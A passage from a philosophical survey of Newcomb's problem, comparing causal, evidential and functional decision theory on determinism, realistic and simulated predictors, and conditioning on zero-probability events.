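|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. Bet 2 therefore looks better. But P is about yesterday, so a follower of CDT gives it the same probability, p, for both acts. Bet 1 is then worth 11p − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10, so CDT recommends Bet 1 by $9 whatever p is. The case doesn't need Omega, because yesterday's state of the world takes the place of a perfect prediction. To face the problem, a person only has to believe in determinism and be offered the bets.

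*Decision-making under determinism* attributes part of the trouble to CDT's requirement that people hold fixed whatever they cannot influence, including the past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together settle the act, so holding both fixed leaves no alternative act to compare it with.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turned this difficulty into a short proof. Alice thinks that a certain deterministic theory is more likely true than false. In the first case, she raises her hand to endorse the theory or keeps it down to deny it, and she cares only about being right. In the second, she gets a large prize if the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with the theory, implies that she raises her hand now. She also gets a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. She cannot affect whether the implication holds, so this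 case has the form of Newcomb's problem, with keeping her hand down as two-boxing. Most causal decision theorists would want her to raise her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second.

Her probabilities on the supposition of each act are as follows. Some are zero because, if the theory is true, H is true exactly when she raises her hand.

| | Theory true, H true | Theory true, H false | Theory false, H true | Theory false, H false |
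|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand up | a | 0 | b | c |
| Hand down | 0 | e | d | f |

Endorsing the theory is the better bet only if a is greater than d + f, and so greater than d. In the Newcomb case, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For keeping it down to be worth more however small the bonus T is relative to the prize M, a + b cannot be greater than d. Then a cannot be greater than d either, which contradicts the first condition.

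The proof covers every theory that values an act by averaging over outcomes with one set of probabilities for each supposed act, including EDT and the standard versions of CDT. EDT avoids the problem because it already rejects two-boxing. Elga surveys how causal theorists could respond. Joyce denies that cases like the second are genuine Newcomb problems. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose excluding from the calculation any combination of act and causal hypothesis that the laws of nature rule out. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws as a predictor whose error rate may be exactly zero, then argues against Elga's premise that Alice brings the same probabilities to both cases. In the model of deliberation that Fusco takes from Skyrms, a chooser's probabilities change as she leans towards an act. The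 two cases have different payoffs, so her probabilities can differ between them by the time she decides.

Kment concludes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the right rule depends on what the chooser believes about determinism. The chooser should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they do not. Her overall valuation averages the EDT and CDT valuations, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. Suzie is sure of determinism, so she follows EDT and takes Bet 2.

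In Newcomb's problem, this rule can give great power to a small suspicion. Suppose Omega is 99% accurate on either assumption, and the chooser gives determinism the same weight, w, when she evaluates each act. One-boxing is then better when

w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000,

or when w is just above one in a thousand. To take both boxes, she would have to be almost sure that nothing outside her influence had settled her choice.

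On Kment's view, a believer in determinism should use EDT even against a mediocre predictor, and someone who rejects determinism outright should use CDT even against a perfect one, so perfection isn't important in itself. But the view may explain why perfection feels important. A record without a single mistake suggests that people's choices are fixed before they make them, and Kment thinks that believing this is a good reason to switch from CDT to EDT. This is compatible with Ahmed's claim that the last percentage point of accuracy deserves no special weight, because Kment gives weight only to what people infer from it.

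### Predicting people by type

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories. Groups differ on average in nearly everything, from how much they like popcorn to how well they play backgammon, so it would be a coincidence if they did not also differ in how often they take one box. A team could sort people by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres, which gives 16 categories. The traits do not have to cause anyone's choice. Height, for example, may help only because it correlates with sex.

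In Neal's main example there are two groups. The larger has 80% of the population, and 5% of its members would take one box. The smaller has 20%, and 55% of its members would. Out of 1,000 people, that means:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Take both boxes | 760 | 90 | 850 |

The obvious method is to predict two boxes for everyone in the larger group and one box for everyone in the smaller. Omega is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, or 73.3%, and about 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 89.4%. Neal wants the same accuracy for both acts, so he has Omega sometimes predict one box for members of the larger group, choosing them at random with probability p. This catches some of the 40 one-boxers there at the price of mistakes about the 760 two-boxers. The two accuracies are equal when

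(110 + 40p)/150 = 760(1 − p)/850,

which gives p = 0.139 and an accuracy of 0.770 for both. No other way of equalising them does better. The adjustment costs something, because the obvious method was right about 87% of people overall. Still, at 0.770 EDT values one box at $770,000 and both at $231,000.

Sometimes Omega's best method is to predict one box for people who will probably take both. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside the group takes both. If Omega predicts one box for a randomly chosen 94% of the group and two boxes for everyone else, it predicts correctly for about 94% of those who take one box and about 94% of those who take both.

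To find out how often each group one-boxes, the team would need what Neal calls guile. People's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what they do with real money, so the team has to put a sample of people in what they believe is the real situation. It must persuade them that the predictor has some accuracy R before it has the data to predict anything, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past players. If the sample's behaviour does not allow that accuracy, the team tries lower figures on new people until it finds one it can achieve. Conceivably no figure would work, because each reduction might make people less predictable, but Neal sees little reason to expect that. Later players will then be told the predictor's true accuracy and have good evidence for it.

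More traits would allow finer predictions, but twenty yes-or-no traits define more than a million categories, far too many to sample one by one. Neal suggests fitting a statistical model in which traits interact only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters instead of about two million. The model's estimates would then be used to sort people into a handful of categories that the team can check directly. These methods are routine, and the obstacles to building his Omega are money and ethics approval.

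### Knowing too much

An accurate predictor is not yet enough for Neal, because he also requires that nothing the chooser knows should change its accuracy from her own point of view. If B stands for everything she knows, then

P(Omega is right given one box and B) = P(Omega is right given both boxes and B) = R.

In the two-group example, suppose Alice knows that she belongs to the larger group and that Omega predicts one-boxing for 13.9% of that group. The opaque box then has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever she does. Taking one box has an expected value of $139,000 and taking both has an expected value of $140,000, so EDT now agrees with CDT that she should take both. If she knows that she is in the smaller group, she knows that the opaque box contains the million, and taking both is again the better choice under both theories.

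The conflict returns if she knows all the figures but not her own group. Taking one box is then evidence that she belongs to the group that tends to do so. The probability that she takes one box and Omega predicted it is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.139 + 0.2 × 0.55 × 1, or about 0.1155. Dividing by 0.15, the probability that she takes one box, gives a 0.770 probability that Omega predicted one box if she takes one. A team that wanted a valid Newcomb problem could therefore group people by a trait few people know about themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants, instead of one they do know, such as height. It could also keep its method secret.

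Viger and colleagues overlooked this in a story meant to embarrass two-boxers. A quiz-show oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says she is, takes both boxes while her friends nod, and leaves with $1,000. Neal points out that she could see how her fellow students felt about one-boxing, and so could work out before choosing that one box was empty. Advocates of EDT would therefore also have told her to take both.

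Neal works through several cases between full knowledge and ignorance. Suppose Omega's accuracy is 0.7 and Alice knows which group she is in and how large each group is, but has no idea how often either one-boxes. If the groups are equally large, she should still think Omega has a 70% chance of being right about her. If they have 80% and 20% of the population, her confidence should be about 72% in the larger group and 63% in the smaller. Private knowledge can also lower her confidence. Alice may have noticed that she has a headache, or thought of an argument for two boxes that she believes hardly anyone else has thought of. In one calculation, her confidence falls from 70% to 56% when she knows she is in a 20% minority on some trait that Omega ignores.

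All these figures are above the threshold, and Neal's condition is stricter than a conflict between the theories requires. In his most lopsided example, someone in the smaller group should think that Omega has a 76.9% chance of being right if she takes one box but only a 28.7% chance if she takes both. The condition fails badly here, but the box is still full with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both. A follower of EDT would value that difference at $56,000, compared with the $1,000 she gives up by taking one box. Closing such gaps completely would take a great deal of self-knowledge.

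Neal offers this as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge. He concedes that whether real players would hold the beliefs the problem needs is an empirical question that nobody is likely to pay to settle. He claims only that such a case is easy to imagine without aliens or future technology. That seems right if the chooser knows little about the prediction method, but there is still some reason to share Bermúdez's doubt if she knows a great deal about herself and about how people like her choose.

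### An experiment with a fictitious program

A Newcomb problem may not even need a working predictor. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book on evidence and causality, observes that suitable predictors are hard to find, but that someone faces the problem as long as she believes her choice has been predicted.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky relied on this in an experiment they published in 1992, which Neal describes. Forty people answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their last choice. One box held 20 points, and the second held either 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of those who had taken only the second box had found the points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. On these figures,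 taking only the second box was worth 230 points on average, and taking both was worth 62.5. In the experiment, 65% took only the second box and 35% took both.

The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same forty people they tested it on. He still finds it plausible that a real program could have done significantly better than chance. The rule relied on only a few dozen answers about a different game, and its accuracy on new people would have to fall almost to chance before EDT stopped recommending one box at Newcomb's original stakes.

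The experiment is weaker evidence about how people choose. The stakes were about a dollar, the session took around 40 minutes, and participants had little reason to think hard or question the program's record. It also shows how readily people accept a claim of predictive success when little depends on it, but not whether they would accept it with a million dollars at stake.

In Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, some people defected when they knew what the other player had done, whether that was defecting or cooperating, but cooperated when they did not know. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking" and suspected that uncertainty about the boxes similarly leads people to take only one. Neal adopts this suggestion, and thinks that people would take both boxes if they could see in detail how their choices came to be correlated with Omega's predictions.

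### One prediction for everyone

Neal illustrates this with a crude predictor that does not examine anybody. It estimates what proportion of a population, say the adults of Toronto, would take one box. If most would, it fills the opaque box for every player. Otherwise it leaves the box empty for every player. Players learn only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%.

Suppose Alice finds both figures equally likely and thinks of herself as a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do so too is

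(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, as it would with an individual predictor of the same accuracy. But everyone in Toronto gets the same opaque box, so whatever is in it, those who take both get $1,000 more than those who take one. The usual taunt to two-boxers, that they never end up rich, does not apply here.

Neal thinks that this case should persuade people to take both boxes, and that the lesson carries over to predictors that sort people into categories. In either case, common influences such as schooling or temperament affect both the chooser's act and the data Omega used, and her act does not change those influences. A follower of EDT can deny that the lesson carries over. With individual predictions, one-boxers and two-boxers in the same city get different boxes, and the one-boxers are richer on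 average. This difference gives the argument for one box much of its appeal, and Neal's crude predictor removes it.

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) also gives some reason to doubt that concrete detail makes intuitions reliable. It is a short play about two professors and their very accurate but fallible machines. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that he will put his finger in, it gives him a shock when he does and would give him a slightly worse one if he did not. If it predicts that he won't, it is harmless and would play a pleasant tune if he touched it. Touching is better either way, so he touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, has a device that predicted last week whether she would shock a visitor today. If it predicted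 that she would not, it gave the visitor twenty shocks at the time. She takes out a stun gun to shock the visitor, because doing so would be evidence that the visitor was spared the twenty shocks.

Both professors look absurd, but their situations are the same in every way that matters, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both are wrong. Elga suspects that incidental details mislead people in at least one of the cases. Readers may, for instance, be unable to stop thinking of the outlets as ordinary outlets. So if someone could build a predictor, people would have one less excuse for refusing to answer Newcomb's question, but they might still disagree about the answer.

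### Simulating the chooser

Omega can predict only so accurately from categories, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal argues that to reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999, Omega would have to measure the chooser's brain in detail, simulate her thoughts in a simulated room, and fill the boxes according to what the simulated chooser does. He doubts that this could be done precisely enough for everyone, even in principle, but he asks what follows if it can.

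He assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which anything that works in the same way as a conscious mind is itself conscious. The simulated chooser would then have the same thoughts as the real one, and neither could tell which she was. Suppose Alice gives each possibility a probability of one half, and wants the real Alice to do well even if she is the simulation. If she is the real Alice, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put the million in the real box. CDT values the difference at

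0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

So CDT and EDT both recommend one box. The CDT calculation does not use Omega's accuracy. Neal concludes that one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT, even though one-boxing seems most attractive in that case. He also concludes that CDT is right to recommend two boxes in his realistic cases.

This result depends on several assumptions. A simulated Alice who doesn't care about the real one has no reason to give up the $1,000, though Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can't be sure that she isn't the real Alice. If simulations are not conscious, Alice knows that she is real, and under CDT she should take both boxes. But she doesn't need much confidence in Neal's view of the mind, because taking one box is better once the probability that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. Even a 1% chance that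 simulations are conscious should be enough, since it would leave about a 0.5% chance that she is one. Someone could also say that a chooser who may be a simulation, and whose decision may come before the boxes are filled, is not facing Newcomb's problem. Neal accepts that description, but holds that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is then impossible.

A team that admitted only philosophers with published answers could be right almost every time without simulating anyone. This doesn't refute his claim that only simulation could reach such accuracy, because the method, like Cassandra's question, relies on information that the chooser also has, and so fails Neal's condition.

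If a single simulation is unreliable, Omega might run three and go with the majority. Neal shows that a chooser should then randomise very slightly. Suppose the real Alice and the three simulations each take one box with probability p. Omega fills the opaque box if at least two simulations take one box, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real Alice does best on average when p is about 0.99983, because she will occasionally take both boxes when Omega has filled the opaque one. She earns an average of eight cents more than if she always took one box. The gain is trivial, but it illustrates Neal's point that the real and simulated choosers are separate agents whose acts can differ.

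### Programs

Perfect prediction of a computer program is routine, because anyone can copy the program's complete stored state. Neal points out that if the program deliberates in an artificial environment, with no camera or other link to the outside world, Omega can copy the environment too. Omega can then run both on a faster machine, see which boxes the program takes, and fill the real boxes accordingly.

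The copy has to receive the same inputs as the original. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a chooser who submits a program that checks a setting called "RetroCausality", takes one box if it is true and takes both if it is false. The program is easy to understand, but a predictor can't say which boxes it will take without knowing the setting's value when the program makes its real choice. A predictor that tests the program with a different value will get the answer wrong.

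Omega also cannot predict every program by reading its code, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Omega can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that answer within a fixed time and running them for that long. A program could still try to run Omega's own code and do the opposite of what Omega predicts, as Scriven's defiant chooser would, but Omega can prevent this by setting the time limit too short for that calculation.

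Neal does not assume that a program should choose as a person should. His argument for one-boxing against a predictor that uses a simulation requires two conscious beings, with the chooser unable to tell which one it is. He is unsure whether a program and its exact duplicate, running on two machines, would be two conscious beings or one. A predictor that runs a duplicate of the program therefore shows that perfect accuracy is possible for some choosers, but it doesn't settle what they ought to do.

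## Conditioning on events of probability zero

Someone who faces a perfect predictor gives probability zero to two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem. Critics who say that nothing can be calculated in this case have these zeros in mind. But a zero prevents the calculation only if it is the probability of an act being conditioned on, and that can happen with a fallible predictor too.

Let a be the probability Alice gives to taking one box. If she is certain that Omega is right, her probabilities are:

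| | Box full | Box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | a | 0 | a |
| Takes both boxes | 0 | 1 − a | 1 − a |

By the ratio formula, the probability that the box is full is a/a = 1 if she takes one box, and 0/(1 − a) = 0 if she takes both. EDT therefore values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000. This holds for any a strictly between 0 and 1, even one in a billion. The zeros inside the table cause no problem because EDT divides only by the totals.

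The calculation fails when a total is zero. If Alice is sure that she will take both boxes, a is 0, and the probability that the box is full given that she takes one is 0/0. The same happens if Omega is imperfect. With an accuracy of 0.9, the entries in the top row would be 0.9a and 0.1a, which are also both zero when a is 0.

Perfection does matter if Alice can see the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, Omega is right 99.9999% of the time, and Alice sees the million. EDT tells her to take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. If Omega is perfect, "she sees the million and takes both" has probability zero, so EDT can't give taking both a value. In Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of EDT, an agent ignores acts of probability zero, so Alice takes one box by default. Ahmed's argument that the last step to certainty deserves no special weight works for the opaque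 box, where EDT's values change smoothly with Omega's accuracy, but with transparent boxes EDT's advice changes abruptly at that step. The same happens in Parfit's Hitchhiker once the traveller is in town and certain that the driver cannot have been wrong.

### Comparing outcomes that cannot be expected

The causal theorist argues for taking both boxes by comparing the outcomes within each column of the table, and each comparison includes an outcome that Alice gives probability zero.

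CDT gives these outcomes weight anyway. If a is 0.5, so is the chance that the box is full, and CDT uses that same figure to value taking both boxes. Half of the weight therefore goes to an outcome that Alice is certain will not happen. CDT assigns these weights using a method of supposing that philosophers call imaging. As Fusco explains, the key feature of imaging is that supposing an act doesn't change the probability of any state that the chooser is certain her act doesn't influence. Alice knows that taking both boxes can't empty the opaque one, so when she supposes that she takes both, the chance that it is full stays at 0.5.

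Causal theorists see nothing wrong with this, because supposing that something happens does not require expecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject CDT but agree on this point. Someone who is certain that she will pick up a $100 note instead of a $1 note can still work out that picking the $1 note would leave her $99 poorer. If she could consider only what she thought might happen, she could not explain her choice.

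The critics reject the particular supposition that Alice's act changes while a good predictor's prediction stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to imagining that a working calculator, adding 6288 and 1048, displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336. This would be a poor way to find out what working calculators do, and they think the supposition about Alice is equally poor. Leslie (1991) makes a similar point about an exact double in another half of the universe. If Leslie threw a stone, the double would throw one too, and "could not fail to, granted that he really was my double". Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done.

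A causal theorist will answer that Alice wants to know what her act causes, and that it doesn't cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every method of supposing has its own notion of dominance. If one holds fixed the link between act and prediction instead of the prediction itself, one-boxing does better. They are right that dominance is then not an independent argument for CDT, though it isn't an argument against CDT either. The zero probabilities don't settle the dispute, since both sides give the same arguments about a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Someone who accepts the causal theorist's comparison when a mismatch between act and prediction is merely improbable needs a further reason to reject it when the probability is zero, such as a proof that a mismatch is impossible.

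### When the chooser is sure of her act

Acts of probability zero are a more serious problem for EDT, because an agent who is certain of what she will do does it by default, even if she gets $1 when she could have had $100. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this point to Spohn (1977).

Such certainty sometimes helps Eve, who follows EDT. In XOR blackmail, she has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. She then gets a letter demanding $1,000 from an honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and Eve will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Paying can't remove termites, but once Eve has the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that there are none. Following EDT, she pays unless she was already certain that she would refuse, in which case she can't assign a value to paying.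 Yudkowsky and Soares borrow Joyce's complaint that a theory that advises people well only after someone has convinced them that they will act well is not much of a theory of rational choice.

Maitzen and Wilson, whose first regress concerned the phrase "how many boxes you will take", build a second one on acts of probability zero. It answers the suggestion that Newcomb's problem could do without a predictor and just state the conditional probabilities. Maitzen and Wilson argue as follows:

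1. To face the problem, the chooser must accept that the box is probably full given that she takes only that box.
2. By the ratio formula, this conditional probability exists only if she gives one-boxing a probability above zero.
3. Unless she accepts the claim in step 1, she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. If she is rational and draws the obvious conclusion, she gives one-boxing probability zero.
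4. So she accepts the claim only if she gives one-boxing a positive probability, and gives it a positive probability only if she accepts the claim, and so on without end.

They have described a harmless circle. Steps 2 and 3 imply that she has both attitudes or neither, not that she must acquire one before the other. A chooser who gives probability 0.45 to "one box and full" and 0.05 to "one box and empty" has both attitudes at once.

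The argument would also rule out most ordinary decisions. Suppose Alice would go out in the rain to a party only if she thought her probability of enjoying it, given that she goes, was high. Step 2 implies that this probability exists only if she might go, and step 3 implies that she might go only if the probability exists and is high. This circularity doesn't show that Alice can't understand the invitation. Step 2 assumes that the ratio formula is the only way to make sense of a conditional probability, and step 3 assumes that a rational person is certain that she will act rationally. Philosophers have challenged both assumptions.

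### Probabilities for one's own acts

Levi and Spohn hold that people who are deliberating should not assign probabilities to their own options. If they are right, the question of how to handle an option with probability zero never comes up. Spohn's reason is that a chooser picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so these probabilities don't affect her choice.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is deciding must regard every option as a serious possibility. She may still give an option probability zero without ruling it out, just as a dart could land on any exact point even though each point has probability zero. The strong thesis is that she should not assign her options any probabilities, including zero.

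His argument for the strong thesis uses bets. Suppose Alice prefers one box to two, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she takes one box. She can pay $9.99 for it, take one box, and make a cent. She would buy the bet at any price below $10. If the prices people will pay for bets measure their beliefs, she is already certain that she will take one box. Taking both is then no longer a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is no longer an option, and a rule of choice would apply to only one act. Levi therefore concludes that probabilities useful for calculating expected values cannot apply to the chooser's own options. He grants that she could have probabilities of some other kind, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon".

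Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, denies that bets measure belief in such cases. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would lie awake all night worrying about the money. A bet on Alice's own choice likewise gives her a new reason to make that choice. Hájek also denies that an act stops being an option for someone who is certain she won't do it. A diner who is certain that she will order the red wine can still order the white. Step 3 of the second regress assumes that a rational agent must be certain of her own rationality, but Hájek thinks she need not be so "smug".

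Hájek argues that people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating, because they are uncertain what they will do and probability is the best theory of uncertainty. A diner who is still thinking about the wine can judge that she is more likely to have red than to have red followed by port, and that she is much less likely to drink petrol. Banning such judgments would also affect beliefs about other things. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then any probability he gives to her worrying is also a probability that he will go.

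A perfect predictor makes this point especially awkward for Levi and Spohn. Alice is certain that the box is full if and only if she takes one box. If she is not allowed to assign a probability to her act, she is not allowed to have any opinion about how likely the box is to be full, even if she has read that Omega filled it for 80% of the people like her. It seems absurd that she should have to give up that opinion when she starts to deliberate.

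Levi draws a conclusion about Newcomb's problem in particular. He takes the predictor's skill to be a high probability of each act given that the demon predicted it. EDT needs the reverse, the probability of each prediction given the act, and to get that Alice needs a probability for the predictions themselves. Suppose she takes one box with probability 0.9 if the demon predicted one and 0.1 if it predicted two, and gives the first prediction a probability of 0.6. Then she takes one box with probability

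0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

She has now assigned a probability to her own act, which Levi forbids. He concludes that this is not a proper decision problem.

However, his objection applies only to that way of specifying the predictor. He approves of theories that evaluate each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, without assigning a probability to the option itself. If the story stipulates that the box is full with probability R given one-boxing, and empty with probability R given two-boxing, these theories can evaluate both options, and they give the same values as EDT.

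Part of the disagreement may also be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that Levi's thesis holds if degrees of belief are defined by a simple betting test, as Frank Ramsey defined them, but fails if that definition is trivially extended. The arguments against having probabilities for one's own acts seem weaker than Hájek's arguments for having them. But if Hájek is right, a chooser can give one of her options probability zero, and EDT still leaves that option's value undefined. Hájek would solve this by giving up the ratio formula.

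### Small chances of error

A simpler remedy is to hold that nobody is completely certain what she will do. A cosmic ray might strike Alice's brain, or her hand might slip. Every act then has a positive probability, so the ratio formula applies. One can then let the chance of an accident shrink towards zero to find the value in the case of certainty. Game theorists do something similar when they suppose that players' hands tremble slightly.

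This remedy fails because the answer depends on how the accidents relate to the prediction. Suppose Alice has a settled disposition to take both boxes but takes only one by accident with small probability e. One predictor reads only her disposition, so it always predicts two boxes. Another also foresees the accidents.

| | Reads only her disposition | Also foresees accidents |
|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0 | e |
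| One box, empty | e | 0 |
| Both boxes, full | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 1 − e | 1 − e |
| Overall accuracy | 1 − e | 1 |
| Probability of the million given one box | 0/e = 0 | e/e = 1 |
| EDT value of one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT value of both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

As e shrinks, the first predictor's overall accuracy rises towards 1, while the second's is always 1. The probabilities of the four outcomes also approach the same values in both columns, because all the probability moves to "both boxes, empty". But however small e is, the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0 with the first predictor and 1 with the second, so EDT recommends both boxes with the first and one box with the second.

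Every value in between is possible too. If a predictor foresees a fraction k of the accidents, the probability of the million given one-boxing is k, and EDT favours one box when k is above 0.001. Someone who knows only that Omega is perfect in the limit, and that Alice is sure to take both boxes, can't work out k. Hájek describes the same difficulty in geometry. A point picked at random from the Earth's surface has zero chance of lying exactly on the equator. One can approach the equator through ever thinner strips around it. Strips of even width imply that a point on the equator has a probability of one half of being in the western hemisphere, but strips that are wider in the west imply a higher probability.

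So "perfect" has to come with a mechanism or a stipulated conditional probability. The mechanism could be a simulation of Alice that reproduces even her slips. The stipulation could be that the box is full with probability 1 given that she takes one box, whatever the chance that she does. Neal's definition of the problem stipulates the predictor's accuracy separately for each act. An unbroken record of predicting two-boxers provides neither a mechanism nor a conditional probability, as Levi's predictor that always says "two" also showed.

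The appeal to accidents is also doubtful because Alice wants to know what to expect if she decides to take one box, and an accident is not a decision. The possibility that her hand slips makes the probability that she takes one box positive, but the probability that she decides to do so may still be zero.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, Eve has to choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose she expects to take the $1 unless a ray strikes. Then taking the $100 is a sure sign of a ray, so its value is $100 − $1,000 = −$900, and under EDT she should take the $1. If she had expected to take the $100, taking the $1 would have been the sure sign, with a value of −$999, and under EDT she should have taken the $100. The possibility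 of a cosmic ray removes the division by zero, but what Eve should do under EDT still depends on what she already expected to do.

### Infinitesimals

One could make the small probability infinitesimal instead of letting it shrink to zero, as defenders of regularity proposed for the claim that Omega is perfect. Alice would give one-boxing the infinitesimal probability ε, and the ratio formula would apply because ε is not zero.

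Hájek objects that such probabilities are "ineffable". Mathematicians can prove that systems of numbers containing infinitesimals exist, but there are many such systems and nobody can single one out. In one construction, an infinitesimal is a class of infinite sequences of ordinary numbers, and two sequences belong to the same class if they agree "almost everywhere". Defining that phrase requires deciding, for every set of positions, whether it counts as almost all of them. The even-numbered positions might count, or the odd-numbered ones. Nobody can write down a complete set of such decisions, so nobody can say exactly which number ε is.

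That is a serious objection if someone wants to know how probable one-boxing is, but it matters less for EDT, which uses only a ratio. If all of ε falls on "one box and full", the ratio is ε/ε = 1, whichever infinitesimal ε is. If all of it falls on "one box and empty", the ratio is 0, and if it divides equally between the two, the ratio is 0.5. Omega's overall accuracy is within an infinitesimal of 1 in every case, so Alice still has to know how Omega treats the rare one-boxer, as she did with ordinary small probabilities.

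### Starting from conditional probabilities

Hájek's own proposal is to reverse the order of definition. Conditional probabilities come first, and the ordinary probability of A is just its probability given something that is bound to be true. Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed theories of this kind. The ratio formula gives way to a product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

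P(A given B) equals the usual ratio, P(A and B)/P(B), when P(B) is positive, but it can still have a value when P(B) is zero.

The proposal is attractive because some of these values are obvious, yet the ratio formula leaves them undefined. Once Alice has seen a die land on an odd number, she gives "it landed even" probability zero, but the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely 1. Half of the equator lies in the western hemisphere, so if a point is chosen at random from the Earth's surface, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator, should be 1/2.

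The same change removes what was left of Maitzen and Wilson's second regress. Alice can accept that the box is probably full given that she one-boxes, even while she is certain that she will take both boxes.

It doesn't tell her what number to use, however. If P(one box) is zero, the product rule becomes

0 = P(full given one box) × 0,

which is true for any number. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows how general this freedom is. There is no logical connection between a person's ordinary probabilities and her probabilities given events of probability zero, so one can take the first from one coherent set of beliefs and the second from another. Two people could be equally sure that they will take both boxes and that Omega has predicted it. One could hold that the box would certainly be full given one-boxing, and the other that it would certainly be empty,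 and neither would be incoherent. Kolmogorov, who made the ratio formula standard, also devised a more elaborate definition that handles the equator. In a choice between two acts, it leaves the same number free.

This repair is still the best one for EDT, because it lets us stipulate the missing conditional probability. If we stipulate that Omega's accuracy is 1 given either act, the expected value under EDT is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, even for someone who is certain of what she will do.

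### Intervening instead of conditioning

The last repair avoids conditioning on the act. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) compares how EDT and CDT calculate probabilities. Under the ratio formula, EDT divides by the probability of the act. CDT involves no division, because it uses the probability of what would happen if an outside influence fixed the act. To calculate this, one takes every possible combination of background factors, such as a person's genes and upbringing, and works out what would happen to someone with those factors if her act were fixed in this way. This probability is defined even if nobody ever performs the act of their own accord.

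Suppose Alice is certain that she will take both boxes and that Omega is perfect. She is then certain that the opaque box is empty. An intervention that made her take one box would not fill it, so CDT values one box at $0 and both at $1,000. EDT gives the same values for the predictor that reads only Alice's disposition. An intervention, like an accident, changes what she does without changing what Omega predicted. Followers of CDT think she should evaluate every act this way. A follower of EDT will say that this ignores the link between her act and Omega's prediction, which is what makes Omega interesting.

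FDT intervenes too, but on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so Omega's prediction changes along with her act. In Newcomb's problem this gives the same values as EDT, except that they do not depend on how likely the agent thought each act was. But to calculate them, she needs a diagram of everything that depends on the output of her procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive one from observation. Omega's record would not be enough to derive it, because a predictor that models her reasoning could have made the same correct predictions as one that just tests for a gene common among one-boxers.

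## What a predictor predicts about a situation that cannot occur

Suppose the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker never predicts wrongly, and she leaves behind Tom, a traveller who never pays a debt he can escape. The natural explanation is that Tom would not have paid if she had taken him to town. But a driver who predicts perfectly never takes anyone like Tom to town, so this explanation relies on what he would do in a situation he can't be in.

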